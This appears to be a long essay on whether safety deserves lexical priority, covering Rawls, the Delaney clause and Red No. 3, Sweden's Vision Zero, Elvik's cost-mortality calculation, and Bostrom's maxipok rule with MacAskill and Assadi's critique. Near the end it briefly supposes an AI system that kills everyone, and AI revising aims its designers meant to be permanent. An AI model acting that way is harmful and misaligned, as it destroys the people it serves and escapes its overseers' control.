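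Stefánsson nevertheless allows that lexical priority may work better in practice than ordinary cost-benefit analysis when a catastrophe is possible and nobody can estimate its probability precisely. Bartha and DesRoches defend their model the same way. This is a good reason to use lexical priority as a rule of thumb, but an official can do so without believing that safety outweighs everything else.

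### Priority only under certain conditions

John Rawls, who introduced the term "lexical priority" into moral philosophy, gave it a more limited role. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he ranked equal basic liberties, such as freedom of speech and conscience, above economic gains. A just society may restrict a liberty only for the sake of liberty, so it may not limit free speech to raise incomes. But Rawls applied this ranking only once social conditions allow people to exercise the liberties effectively. Before then, he thought, restrictions could be acceptable if they were necessary to reach those conditions. He argued that as a society grows richer, further economic gains matter less to people than liberty does.

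Rawls's priority is therefore conditional, though lexical once it applies. A similar rule might give safety priority only after everyone has enough food and medical care.

Rawls also saw that the first principle in a lexical ranking must be one that a society can fully satisfy. A society can secure equal liberties and then turn to its economy. If it had to maximise total happiness first, it would never finish, and the later principles would never apply. Minimising the risk of catastrophe has the same problem, because there is nearly always some way to lower the risk further. A fixed standard, such as a yearly risk below one in a million, would let a society pursue other goods once it had met the standard, but it would bring back the sharp boundary that Stefánsson objects to.

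Putting a condition on the priority of safety limits how long it lasts, but doesn't make it less strict while it applies. If safety came first only while the yearly risk was above one in a thousand, then until the risk fell to that level, a town choosing between a library and a swimming pool would still have to pick the safer one, even if their risks differed only in the ninth decimal place.

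## Two zero-risk rules in practice: food additives and road deaths

Nobody can refuse every risk in every choice, but a legislature can refuse a single kind of risk. The United States Congress did this in 1958 with the Delaney clause, which bars any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, regardless of its dose or usefulness. In 1997 the Swedish parliament adopted Vision Zero, the goal of eventually eliminating deaths and serious injuries from road traffic. The Delaney clause binds officials in every decision about an additive, whereas Vision Zero lets them decide how fast to move towards its goal.

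### The Delaney clause

The clause is named after James Delaney, a New York congressman who led an inquiry into chemicals in food. Companies need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to use a new additive, which normally depends on whether the agency can be reasonably certain that the additive will do no harm. Under the clause, the FDA can no longer make that judgement once a suitable test shows that the additive causes cancer in any animal. The legal scholar Merrill explains that Congress later put nearly the same wording into the rules on colourings and on drugs for farm animals. The FDA also may not consider an additive's economic benefits, and Merrill notes that this applies even to packaging chemicals that seep into food.

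The Delaney Clause covers only a small part of the risk of cancer from food, because it doesn't apply to naturally occurring carcinogens. The FDA sets a permitted level for aflatoxin, a carcinogen that mould produces on peanuts, but the clause bars it from setting one for a carcinogenic dye.

When Congress passed the clause, scientists knew of few chemicals that caused cancer. Laboratories then tested many more chemicals, often at very high doses, and chemists learned to detect ever smaller traces in food. As a result, the clause applied to more and more products even though its wording hadn't changed.

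### Who added the conditions

Congress itself made the first exception in 1962. Farmers were using a carcinogenic hormone, diethylstilbestrol, to make cattle grow faster, and Congress allowed such drugs as long as an approved test found no residue in the meat. Whether a drug was legal therefore depended partly on how sensitive the test was.

The next exception was for saccharin. In March 1977 the FDA announced a plan to ban it, after Canadian researchers found bladder tumours in rats that ate a diet of 5% saccharin. A person would have had to drink hundreds of cans of diet soda a day to match that dose. The FDA had already banned cyclamate, so Americans had no other artificial sweetener, and diabetics and dieters protested. In November Congress imposed an 18-month moratorium on any ban, required a warning label and ordered more research. It renewed the moratorium repeatedly. Scientists later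 concluded that the tumours came from a process in rats that does not occur in people, and Congress stopped requiring the label in 2000.

Regulators tried to add a risk threshold to the Delaney Clause. In 1986 the FDA approved two cosmetic dyes that caused cancer in animals, because it estimated users' lifetime cancer risk at no more than one in 19 billion for one dye and one in nine million for the other. A federal appeals court rejected the approvals in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), holding that the clause has no exception for trivial risks.

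The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pesticides, had the same experience. For raw crops, the law then let the EPA weigh a pesticide's benefits against its risks. But if processing concentrated the residue above the limit for the raw crop, it counted as a food additive and the clause applied. A residue that was legal on fresh tomatoes could become illegal when a cannery boiled the tomatoes down to paste. The EPA allowed four carcinogenic pesticides in certain processed foods because it considered the risk negligible. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), another federal appeals court struck down that decision and left any change to Congress. *The 37 year history of the Delaney Clause* (1996) also mentions lawsuits against agencies that did not follow the clause to the letter.

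Following the clause to the letter could make food more dangerous. Suppose an old pesticide damages nerves but causes no cancer in animals, while a new one is much milder but causes a few tumours in rats at very high doses. The clause would keep the new pesticide out of processed food, and farmers would go on using the old one.

In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause, as AgGateway's *Delaney amendment* records. The clause still applied to other additives, colourings and animal drugs, although several newspapers reported that Congress had abolished it. For pesticides, the EPA must now find a "reasonable certainty" that total exposure to a residue will not harm people. This standard is less strict on cancer, but it also covers other harms, treats raw and processed food alike and normally adds an extra margin of safety for children. The EPA may also continue to allow some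 residues above the usual limit if the pesticide protects consumers from a greater health danger.

The courts did accept one condition from a regulator. In 1984 an appeals court let the FDA approve a dye containing traces of a carcinogenic impurity, because the dye as a whole had not caused cancer in tests. But the broadest exceptions all came from Congress. The clause is an unconditional commitment for the officials who apply it, but the country's commitment has always depended on Congress's willingness to accept the results.

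### Red No. 3

Without an exception, the clause can ban a substance that regulators do not consider dangerous to people. Red No. 3 is a cherry-red dye used in sweets, cakes and some medicines. In January 2025 the FDA (2025) revoked its approval "as a matter of law", in response to a petition citing two studies in which male rats developed cancer after high doses. The agency said that the dye causes these cancers through a hormonal mechanism specific to rats, that people usually consume far less of it, and that the available evidence did not support claims of a risk to people. Food manufacturers have until 15 January 2027 to remove the dye, and drug makers have another year.

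The law firm Covington, in *FDA Announces Revocation of Authorization* (2025), points out that the clause makes the dye legally "unsafe" even though the FDA found no risk to human health. Likewise, according to FDLI's *Food Additive Reform*, the FDA had to withdraw its approval of a group of synthetic flavourings in 2018 even though it called their use "safe for human consumption".

An official who gave safety lexical priority could still have kept Red No. 3 for its colour if she were certain that it posed no risk to people. The clause does not allow this, because it depends on the result of an animal test rather than the risk to people, and so it does not maximise safety, even against cancer.

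A rule like this still has advantages. Companies that profit from an additive have an incentive to argue that its risk is tiny, but officials can't be talked into underestimating a risk whose size they aren't allowed to consider. Mistaken bans also do little harm when there are good substitutes, as there are for a red dye. Congress stepped in over saccharin in 1977, when Americans had no such substitute for it.

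### Vision Zero

Sweden's policy began with the moral claim that deaths and serious injuries on the roads "can never be ethically acceptable". The claim appears in a transport ministry memorandum, reprinted in part in *The Vision Zero and its Consequences* (Belin, Johansson and colleagues, 1997). The memorandum compares roads with railways and airlines, whose designers had always assumed that no serious accidents should happen. In the early 1990s, Swedish car drivers died at a rate of 5.8 per billion kilometres travelled, compared with 0.07 for trains and zero for commercial airlines.

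Until then, Swedish road safety work had mainly tried to make people drive better. Vision Zero assumes that people will always make mistakes and gives the designers of roads and vehicles the ultimate responsibility for making those mistakes survivable. Planners base the acceptable speed on a given road on the force a human body can withstand. Drivers must still follow the rules, but if they don't, the designers must take further steps. Speeds can rise as roads and cars become safer, so the goal does not require people to stop driving.

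Belin and colleagues thought it was neither possible nor particularly meaningful to say when Sweden would reach the goal or what it would cost. The same memorandum valued preventing one death at SEK 12.9 million, a figure used to calculate whether road safety measures were worth their cost. But Claes Tingvall, one of its authors, wrote elsewhere that any measure that could save lives must be taken unless something more cost-effective would save as many. This comes close to lexical priority for road safety, which raises the question of what would happen if a government acted on it.

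### Elvik's calculation for Norway

The Norwegian transport researcher Rune Elvik tried to answer that question in *Can injury prevention efforts go too far?* (1999). He drew up a hypothetical programme for Norway, where about 300 people died on the roads each year, and estimated that carrying out all of it would reduce the number to about 90. He then estimated how many other people would die because the programme made the country poorer.

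A country that spends more on crash barriers has less to spend on other things. Higher taxes, or working time lost to slower journeys, leave households with less money for good food, warm homes, newer cars and medical care. The government may also have less for hospitals. These losses very slightly raise many people's risk of dying. Across millions of people, the increases add up to some extra deaths, although nobody can tell which deaths they are.

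Suppose that a programme prevents D road deaths a year at a cost of C in lost income, and that each loss of L in income leads to one extra death. The number of lives it saves on balance is then

D − C/L

This is positive only if C/D, the cost of preventing one road death, is less than L.

Elvik estimated L from several analyses of income and mortality in Norway, which gave values from NOK 25 million to NOK 317 million (about $3.8 million to $47.5 million). Using the lowest value, he found that the programme would prevent 210 road deaths a year but cause about 1,355 other deaths, a net increase of about 1,145.

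These numbers imply that the programme would cost about NOK 34 billion a year, roughly 3% of Norway's national income at the time. That is about NOK 161 million for each road death prevented, more than ten times the value in the Swedish memorandum, though the comparison leaves out the injuries that the programme would also prevent. With the cost held fixed, the result depends heavily on L:

| Income loss that leads to one death (L) | Extra deaths a year from lost income | Effect on total deaths a year |
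|---|---|---|
| NOK 25 million | 1,355 | 1,145 more |
| NOK 161 million | 210 | No change |
| NOK 317 million | 107 | 103 fewer |

Elvik's range therefore includes values at which the programme would save lives on balance. He claimed only that nobody could rule out that a massive effort to eliminate road deaths would increase total mortality. His lowest value also implies that income affects mortality very strongly. About 45,000 people died in Norway each year in the late 1990s, so 1,355 extra deaths would mean that losing about 3% of national income raised deaths by 3%. If that relationship held more widely, doubling a country's income would halve its death rate. At the highest value, the same loss of income would raise deaths by only about 0.24%.

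A less ambitious programme could avoid most of the problem. In a separate report, Elvik (1999) estimated that Norway could prevent about 180 road deaths a year using only measures whose benefits exceeded their costs. If the two estimates are comparable, those measures would prevent most of the deaths that the full programme would, and a large part of the NOK 34 billion would presumably go on preventing the last 30 or so deaths.

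### The dispute over income and mortality

Richer people live longer on average, but that alone doesn't show that losing money shortens lives. Illness can make people poor, and education can improve both income and health. Elvik acknowledged that no study of income and mortality fully met the usual criteria for establishing a cause, though he thought the evidence on balance favoured a causal link.

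Sven Ove Hansson objects to using the relationship in this way. Regulations also create business, so their cost is not the same as a fall in total income. The workers who build a crash barrier, for example, earn wages and spend them. This reply only partly succeeds, because the same workers could have built a clinic, which the country now has to do without. But it does undermine the arithmetic, because Elvik's values for L come from comparing death rates at different levels of income, and they may not apply when a government moves money from one use to another without reducing total income much.

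The number of deaths also depends on who loses the money. A tax on wealthy people would probably cause fewer deaths than one that raised the same amount from families struggling to heat their homes. Critics of the method add that people tend to live longer in more equal societies, so a single value of L for a whole country can be seriously misleading.

These objections leave the size of the effect very uncertain but do not show that it is zero. As long as L is finite, a safety programme that costs more than L for each death it prevents will increase total deaths. A government that would pay any price to prevent the last road death will eventually exceed that limit, even if L is much larger than Elvik thought. The ban on Red No. 3 is an extreme case. If the dye poses no risk to people, D is zero and any income lost in replacing it could only add deaths, though the loss is probably so small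 that the expected number of added deaths is also close to zero.

### Whether an unreachable goal can be rational

Elvik's calculation applies to a government that tries to reach zero deaths through spending. The usual reply is that Vision Zero sets a direction without fixing a budget. In *Vision Zero*, Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson (2007) considered the common criticism that the goal is irrational because nobody can achieve it. They thought that a rational goal must be one people can get closer to, but that they need not be able to reach it. Political movements, for example, have always fought for freedom and justice without expecting to achieve either once and for all.

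A goal also has to guide what people do. Under Vision Zero, road deaths and serious injuries in Sweden should fall, eventually to none, but the policy sets no date for reaching zero. Governments have therefore set interim targets, such as at most 220 deaths in 2020. These targets also help with motivation. Psychologists have found that people usually try harder when a goal is harder, unless it seems hopeless. When researchers interviewed 20 Swedish local politicians in the mid-2000s, most of them called Vision Zero important but unrealistic. An official who thinks zero deaths is unrealistic may still work hard to get from 260 to 220.

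The Norwegian researcher Beate Elvebakk doubts that aiming for zero makes much difference. Someone who wants to reduce serious accidents as far as possible and someone who wants to eliminate them will both do what they can. But they may disagree about when to stop. If a crash barrier would cost more than the official value of the lives it would save, an official who follows that calculation will leave the road as it is and regard the remaining deaths as the right number. An official who follows Vision Zero may also leave the road as it is, for lack of money, but will treat this as a temporary compromise and keep looking for a cheaper barrier.

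Police forces already work this way. They have limited budgets, but no government sets a target for the economically optimal number of murders. Under this reading, Vision Zero's goal is unconditional but its spending is not, so Elvik's calculation does not undermine it. But this gives officials little guidance on how much to spend this year, so they need another basis for deciding. In Sweden, they can use the overall aim of transport policy. *Uppföljning av de transportpolitiska målen 2026* (2026), a review by the government's transport analysis agency, Trafikanalys, gives that aim as an economically efficient and sustainable transport system.

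Sweden also tried to make part of the policy binding. *Vision Zero*, by Belin and Tillgren, examines attempts between 1997 and 2009 to make the designers of the road system legally responsible for preventing serious injuries. Parliament had adopted the goal unanimously in 1997, perhaps because it did not yet place a burden on anyone. Conflicts of interest appeared when the people affected began to see the burdens such a law would place on them. It was also unclear who the designers were and which of their activities the law should regulate.

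### Road deaths since 1997

In 2025, 203 people died on Swedish roads, ten fewer than in 2024 and the fewest since the Second World War, according to Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2025*. That was 19 deaths per million people, the lowest rate in the European Union (The Brussels Times, *EU road deaths fell 3% in 2025 but stark gaps remain*, 2026). Deaths have fallen by about 61% from the preliminary count of 525 in 1996, the last full year before Vision Zero. A small part of this fall may reflect a change in counting, because the official figures have systematically left out suicides since 2010.

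It is hard to tell how much of the fall came from Vision Zero. Road deaths had already dropped from 904 in 1989 to 572 in 1995, or about 7% a year, and Belin and colleagues thought the main reason was that traffic had stopped growing. From 1996 to 2025 the average fall was about 3% a year. The slower rate doesn't show that the policy failed, because the easiest improvements may have come first and deaths might otherwise have risen again with traffic. But supporters of such policies have seldom tested their effect. Elvik et al. found no quantitative analysis in an earlier paper that called Vision Zero a radical innovation. They also noted that a study of a similar Dutch policy had not included a test of whether deaths fell faster after the policy began.

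Sweden is also behind its own schedule. The government wants at most 133 road deaths in 2030, which would require deaths to fall by about 8% a year, as Gullström reported in *WHO* (2026). Between 2011 and 2025, they fell by just over 3% a year. In May 2026 about 40 organisations published a plan with more than 300 measures to speed up progress, according to SAFER (2026), a Swedish research centre that contributed to it.

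Norway has based its road safety policy on Vision Zero since 2001, according to the Institute of Transport Economics. In the first ten months of 2026, 98 people died on its roads (Rizvi, *Flere dør i trafikken*, 2026). By 1 October the toll was already the highest in ten years (Sundby, *Ulykker på veiene*, 2026). The 98 deaths were still far below the 300 a year of the late 1990s and not very far above the 90 that Elvik expected from his full programme. This doesn't test his prediction about other deaths, because Norway never carried out the programme as he had costed it. But cars have become much safer since 1999, and new technology can make affordable a level of safety that would once have been ruinously expensive.

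### Which risks count

Anyone pursuing Vision Zero has to decide which injuries count as road traffic injuries. The Swedish Transport Administration, in *Minnesanteckningar GNS möte nr 2 maj 2026* (2026), estimated that about 5,000 people were seriously injured in road accidents in 2025, about 5% more than the year before. It listed separately about 2,700 pedestrians seriously hurt in falls in the street. Breaking a hip on an icy pavement is as bad as breaking it in a collision, but a city that moved money from clearing ice to building barriers could reduce road accident injuries while more people were hurt overall.

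The 1997 memorandum also mentioned an estimate that vehicle emissions gave several hundred people in Sweden cancer every year. That was of the same order as the number who died in crashes, but Vision Zero covers only accidents. A government that judged its transport policy by Vision Zero alone could reduce the harm from crashes while overlooking a rise in deaths from pollution.

Vision Zero makes one such choice openly, by prioritising the prevention of severe injuries over minor ones. Planners have replaced traffic lights with roundabouts, where drivers tend to have more collisions but at lower speeds, so fewer people die. Whether a roundabout is safer than the lights it replaced can therefore depend on whether safety is measured by deaths or by total accidents.

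Counting every death, whatever its cause, would let a government compare barriers with hospitals and avoid the result that Elvik warned about. It could also compare old pesticides with new ones and would have no reason to ban a dye that harms nobody. But Elvik argued that as long as there are too few organs for transplants, minimising all deaths would require a survival lottery, in which the government draws healthy people at random and kills them for their organs. Total mortality would fall because each death could save several patients. Almost everyone would reject the lottery, including people who want far fewer deaths, because they also care about how a government treats the people it is trying to protect.

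## The rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe

The Delaney clause and Vision Zero each single out one kind of harm, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a rule that does the same for humanity as a whole. He called it maxipok, short for "maximise the probability of an OK outcome", where an OK outcome is one that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule appeals to longtermists, who think that what matters most about today's biggest decisions is how they affect the far future.

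### The argument from the size of the future

Bostrom introduced the rule, which he called maxipok, in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%, and argued that even a 1% chance would deserve very serious attention. He also worried that people prefer causes that make them feel good. Working to prevent a future extinction gives less of that feeling because it isn't hurting anyone today. He hoped a simple rule would help people set better priorities.

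Bostrom contrasted maxipok with maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Some risk of extinction will always remain, so extinction is the worst case whatever people do. Someone following maximin would therefore choose whatever is best on the assumption that extinction is near, which Bostrom joked would mean partying.

He supplied the numbers a year later in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10¹³ stars. If 10¹⁰ people could live around each star, the supercluster could support 10²³ people at a time, and each second of delay in settling it would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives. If computers powered by the stars ran simulated minds instead, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

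Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, although these numbers seem to be a reason to develop technology as fast as possible. His reason was that galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last for years or decades. He estimated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. To see why, suppose that a surviving civilisation would produce value at a steady rate for T years. A delay of d years loses at most d/T of the total, while an extra percentage point of survival is worth 0.01 of it. The delay is therefore worth accepting if d is below 0.01T, which is 10 million years if T is one billion.

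Bostrom concluded that for anyone trying to maximise total well-being, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". He thought people who value friendship, beauty or noble character could reach much the same conclusion. They need only accept that a good life matters just as much when many other people also have good lives, or when it lies far in the future.

The argument compares safety only with speed. It shows that when a good future begins matters very little, but it doesn't cover how good that future will be. If a good future could last one billion years, making it permanently 5% worse would lose as much value as starting it 50 million years late.

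### Whom the rule is for

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) restates the rule, maxipok, and recommends it to people acting "out of an impersonal concern for humankind as a whole" (quoted in Beckstead 2013, *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*). A mother deciding how to spend the evening with her children is not acting from that concern, so the rule doesn't tell her to spend it on safety work. In 2002 Bostrom had called maxipok a rule of thumb at best, because people clearly have moral aims besides preventing a global disaster, and he repeated in 2013 that it was only a rule of thumb. As Bostrom presents it, the rule is a conditional commitment, although the phrase "priority number one, two, three and four" sounds unconditional.

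The rule also depends on counting people who do not yet exist. Bostrom considered the view that only people who are alive now or will be born anyway matter. On that view, extinction would be bad because it would cut short about six billion lives, the world's population when he wrote, by an average of perhaps 40 years each. He placed that loss of 240 billion years of life in the same range as the toll of poverty, hunger and disease. Existential risk would then be a very important problem but wouldn't dominate all the others, and a donor would have to work out where their money could do the most good.

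Existing people have even more to lose in a catastrophe if some of them could live long enough to benefit from space colonisation. Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs below about 1%. If these people could live for billions of years, even a 1% chance would be worth an enormous amount to them. But they would have to be alive when the technology arrived, so they would also want it soon, and would need to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. Bostrom later examined this problem for superintelligent AI. Someone who cares only about existing people can therefore have strong reasons to want safety, but has no reason to put it ahead of everything else.

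### Making the future better as well as likelier

Some effective altruists went further than Bostrom and cited his argument as their main reason for thinking that the best charities must work chiefly on existential risk. Beckstead agreed that the far future matters most, but pointed out that people can affect it without preventing a catastrophe. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have a little later. The framers of the United States Constitution, by contrast, could easily have written a different document, and Americans would still be living with the difference. Beckstead calls such lasting differences trajectory changes. Preventing extinction is an extreme trajectory change, but not necessarily the one people are best placed to bring about.

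MacAskill and Assadi develop this objection in *Beyond Existential Risk*. They compare each action with a baseline in which the person wastes the time or money they could have spent on it. The gain from an action x is

ΔEVx = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

The symbols have these meanings:

- ΔEVx is the change in expected value from doing x instead of the baseline action, b.
- Px is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if the person does x, and Pb is that probability under the baseline.
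- Kx is the expected value of the future if the person does x and no catastrophe happens, and Kb is the same for the baseline.

Value is measured relative to a catastrophe, which counts as zero, so the expected value of x is Px × Kx. The first term of the formula, (Px − Pb)Kb, is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of survival. The second, Px(Kx − Kb), is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if humanity survives. Someone who follows maxipok considers only existential impact.

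Their example of a strong world government, which would remove a 1% risk of extinction but make the whole future 5% less valuable, shows how this can go wrong. If declining the government is the baseline, Pb is 0.99, and Kb can be set at 1. With the government, Px is 1 and Kx is 0.95. The existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. The total is −0.04, so humanity does better by declining. Someone following maxipok would count only the +0.01 and so accept the government.

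The two options are equally good if the government makes the future exactly 1% worse. In general, a measure is worth taking if the share of future value it costs is below 1 − Pb/Px, so a society should be willing to give up more when a measure removes more risk:

| Risk without the measure | Risk with the measure | Break-even loss of future value |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 1% |
| 10% | 5% | 5.3% |
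| 20% | 10% | 11.1% |
| 50% | 10% | 44.4% |

If the risk of catastrophe is high and a measure would remove most of it, maxipok will usually give the right answer, because few measures would make the future 44% worse. The rule is least reliable when the risk is already low and the remaining safety measures would significantly reduce freedom or diversity.

Someone following maxipok would accept any loss in any row of the table, unless the loss was itself an existential catastrophe. Suppose that losing 90% of the future's value would count as one. To remove a 1% risk of extinction, they would accept a world government that destroyed 89% of that value, leaving an expected value of 0.11 instead of 0.99, but would refuse one that destroyed 90%. Stefánsson objected to the same kind of sharp boundary in the rule that gives preventing a catastrophe absolute priority.

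Maxipok can also lead people to miss opportunities. For example, a donor might have to choose between two grants when the chance of survival is 90%. The first would raise that chance by 0.1 percentage points, for an existential impact of 0.001. The second would pay for a campaign to put an expiry date in a treaty on the ownership of space, so that later generations could correct its mistakes. If this made the future 0.5% better, its trajectory impact would be 0.9 × 0.005 = 0.0045. A donor following maxipok would make the first grant and do less than a quarter as much good. These numbers are invented, but MacAskill and Assadi do suggest requiring governments to renew major treaties, temporarily banning claims to territory in space, and holding wide public debate about values before any irreversible decision.

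### When only survival would matter

Maxipok would still be a good rule if nearly all possible futures were either almost worthless or almost as good as possible, and nothing people did could produce a future in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. Bostrom had raised the idea in an email that Beckstead published, writing that the concept of existential risk is more useful if likely futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones than if they vary continuously.

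If Dichotomy is true, every future without a catastrophe has almost the same value, so Kx and Kb are nearly equal and the trajectory impact is close to zero. If people can also change the chance of catastrophe by a meaningful amount, which MacAskill and Assadi do not dispute, then the best action overall will be the best, or nearly the best, at reducing existential risk.

Someone who believes in Dichotomy would have to describe the world government differently. If every future is worth either 0 or 1, no government can make every future 5% worse. It can only create a 5% chance that the future will be worthless, perhaps because the authoritarian control never ends and becomes steadily worse. A worthless future would be an existential catastrophe, so the government would raise existential risk from 1% to 5%, and someone following maxipok would turn it down. The rule's defenders can therefore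 accept all the arithmetic, and the disagreement is about which futures are possible.

Dichotomy seems unlikely at first, because a dictator with permanent control of the world could use that power for good, evil or anything in between. MacAskill and Assadi examine three arguments for it.

#### Convergence on the best

Bostrom suggested in his email that many good enough civilisations might "asymptote to the optimal track", or get closer and closer to the best possible path. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures any object that comes close enough. A society good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might similarly go on to achieve 90%, because people would keep discovering what is right and acting on it.

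The immortal dictator is also a problem for this argument, because such a ruler might learn what is good and not care. Even if learning what is good made people want to promote it, a ruler who liked their present aims could avoid hearing the arguments. Pressure from cultural evolution would not force everyone into the same kind of society, since people who understood the pressure could agree to resist it.

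A defender could reply that people with quasilinear preferences, whose private wants run out before their moral ones, would spend most of a great fortune on doing good. But some selfish wants never run out. Millions of people who each want to be the richest in the world can compete without end, even though any one of them would be satisfied by getting there. People who want to do good may also be mistaken about what it is, and spend their fortunes on endless temples to a favoured god. Sharing evidence might lead people who want to do whatever is right to agree, but not people who only want their own religion to win.

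#### A ceiling on value

Dichotomy could also be true if total value had an upper limit that was fairly easy to approach. MacAskill and Assadi describe a utopia in which a hundred billion very happy and free people live on a restored Earth with little suffering. Hardly anyone would give it up for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. This suggests that the utopia already has a large part of all possible value.

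One bounded scale is V = tanh(W), where W is total well-being and tanh is a function that rises towards 1 but never reaches it. When W is 3, V is about 0.995, so increasing well-being a hundredfold, to 300, would add only about 0.005. All larger futures would then be almost equally good. But if W were already 3 today, there would be almost nothing to gain from humanity's survival. Maxipok works only if the limit falls within a narrow range, low enough for most surviving civilisations to come close to it but high enough for the present world to be far below it.

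A limit on total value also makes the right choice today depend on how much well-being exists elsewhere, including in ancient societies and on unknown planets. If that total is very large, humanity can change it only slightly, and over such a small range value rises almost in a straight line with well-being. A future twice as large would then be about twice as good, and the two clusters would disappear.

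Negative value is a more serious problem. A limit on goodness is plausible, but a limit on badness is much less so, because ten times as many people in agony seems about ten times as bad. Futures could then range continuously from worthless to terrible. About 10²² star systems are within reach, so a future in which all of them were used to create suffering could be more than 10²² times as bad as the utopia is good. If the chance of such a future were greater than about one in 10²², humanity's survival would have negative expected value, and the best policy might be to hasten extinction.

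We can't rule out vast numbers of lives not worth living by arguing that most beings in such a future would choose to die. Every future ruler would have to allow it, and nobody can be certain of this to one part in 10²². Someone who defends maxipok by assuming a limit on how good the future can be therefore also needs to assume a limit on how bad it can be.

#### The best uses of resources

Even without convergence or a ceiling, the best use of matter and energy might be vastly better than almost every other use. MacAskill and Assadi call whatever produces the most value per unit of resources "valorium". If pleasure is the only good, valorium might be a kind of computer that produces as much pleasure as possible from each joule of energy. A civilisation that filled space with valorium would have an enormously good future, and civilisations that didn't would achieve almost nothing in comparison.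 MacAskill and Assadi make this precise by asking whether the other likely and worthwhile uses of resources are on average less than a thousandth as good as the best ones.

The comparison has to be with likely uses, not all possible ones. Almost every way of arranging metal fails to produce a working car, but General Motors produces working cars because it is trying to.

Some people report extreme differences between experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In a survey that MacAskill and Assadi cite, over half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness grow roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, so each doubling of the stimulus adds only the same small amount, and pleasant feelings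 may follow a similar law.

A thought experiment gives another estimate. Suppose you could have ten years as good as the best experiences of your life, or three days of the best experience that is physically possible, followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so if you prefer the ten years, you must think the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as your own best ones. MacAskill and Assadi think most people would choose the ten years or be unsure.

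This is weak evidence about beings of the far future. People did not evolve to be happy, and their greatest joys may be smaller than their worst pains only because an animal can lose its life in a moment but can't gain anything comparable as quickly. If beauty or knowledge is good in itself, it's even harder to know how much better the best examples could be. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about valorium, which seems right, but maxipok's defenders would need it to be very probable.

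### Divided resources and uncertainty

Several groups with different values might divide up space. If valorium exists and one group devotes its territory to producing it, the total value of the future will depend on how much territory that group has. A group with 30% of the available resources would achieve about 30% of the value of the best possible future. Such a future is neither almost worthless nor almost the best possible, even though each star system on its own is one or the other.

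People today could also affect the division. If public debate about values raised the group's share from 30% to 31%, the future would be about 3.3% better without any change in the risk of catastrophe. When the chance of survival is 90%, this improvement is worth as much as raising that chance to 93%.

The argument against maxipok is strongest when few groups settle space. If thousands of independent groups did, some would do well and others badly, and the average outcome might be much the same whatever anyone did beforehand. Surviving until then would matter most, as maxipok implies. But if the groups all came from a few countries or companies, their values would not be independent, and early decisions could shift the average a great deal.

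MacAskill and Assadi's other general argument is based on uncertainty. Suppose you think Dichotomy, the view that futures come in two clusters, is as likely as the view that their value varies continuously. Suppose also that both views assign the same value to the best futures. A reform that would make the future 5% better on the continuous view and change nothing on Dichotomy then has an expected benefit of 2.5%. Some doubt about Dichotomy is therefore enough to make trajectory impact worth considering.

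This averaging fails if the best futures are far better on the view with two clusters, because that view will dominate the calculation. MacAskill and Assadi reply that the same reasoning leads to absurd results. If a view on which valorium is 1,000 times better than other uses deserves extra weight for its higher stakes, a view on which it is 100,000 times better deserves 100 times more. Nobody has grounds for thinking the second view 100 times less likely, so it dominates the calculation until someone proposes a more extreme view, such as one with a factor of ten billion. The expected value then grows without limit. They take this as a sign that the method gives extreme views too much weight. There is no agreed way to compare value between moral theories, so this part of their case is less secure than the part about divided resources.

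### Whether smaller changes last

Another defence of maxipok is that only an existential catastrophe has permanent effects. The effects of wars and dictatorships, however momentous they seem, may fade over millions of years, in which case Kx and Kb would be nearly equal after all.

MacAskill and Assadi point out that this would support a narrower rule, maximising the chance that civilisation survives. If a dictatorship's effects always fade, a permanent dictatorship isn't a danger. They add that an AI system that killed everyone might carry on its own civilisation, which humans had started. The narrower rule would therefore give no reason to work on making AI share human values, which many people who accept maxipok regard as the most urgent task.

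They also deny that the effects must fade. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can, could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because it could store copies of itself and check each new version against the original. A group that settled a distant star system might be able to hold it against much stronger attackers, so the first division of space could last. Even a short-lived event could matter, since a dictator who held power for 10 years might use them to secure another 20 and acquire such an AI during that time.

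MacAskill and Assadi judge that a permanent outcome of this kind is at least as likely this century as extinction, though they give only mechanisms and no calculation. AI systems that kept learning might revise aims that their designers had meant to be permanent. But the objection doesn't depend on a high probability. A reform that would make the future 5% better if it lasted, and has a one in ten chance of lasting, is still worth 0.5% of the future's value in expectation.

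### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Defenders of maxipok have replied that a rule of thumb cannot be true or false, and that people should judge maxipok by how often it leads to good decisions compared with other rules they could realistically follow. A doctor's rule to suspect the most common illness first is a good one even though some patients have rare diseases. Likewise, a single example involving an imaginary world government does not settle whether maxipok is a good rule.

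The reply is partly that MacAskill and Assadi criticise a stronger claim than Bostrom made. They restate maxipok as a claim about the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future. In those decisions, any action that is near the best overall must also be close to the best at reducing existential risk. They suggest that "near the best" could mean achieving 90% of the greatest possible impact, and "close" could mean 88%. Bostrom's rule of thumb might be defended just by showing that most permanent mistakes would destroy over 90% of the future's value. Those mistakes would then count as existential catastrophes, which someone following maxipok would already be trying to prevent.

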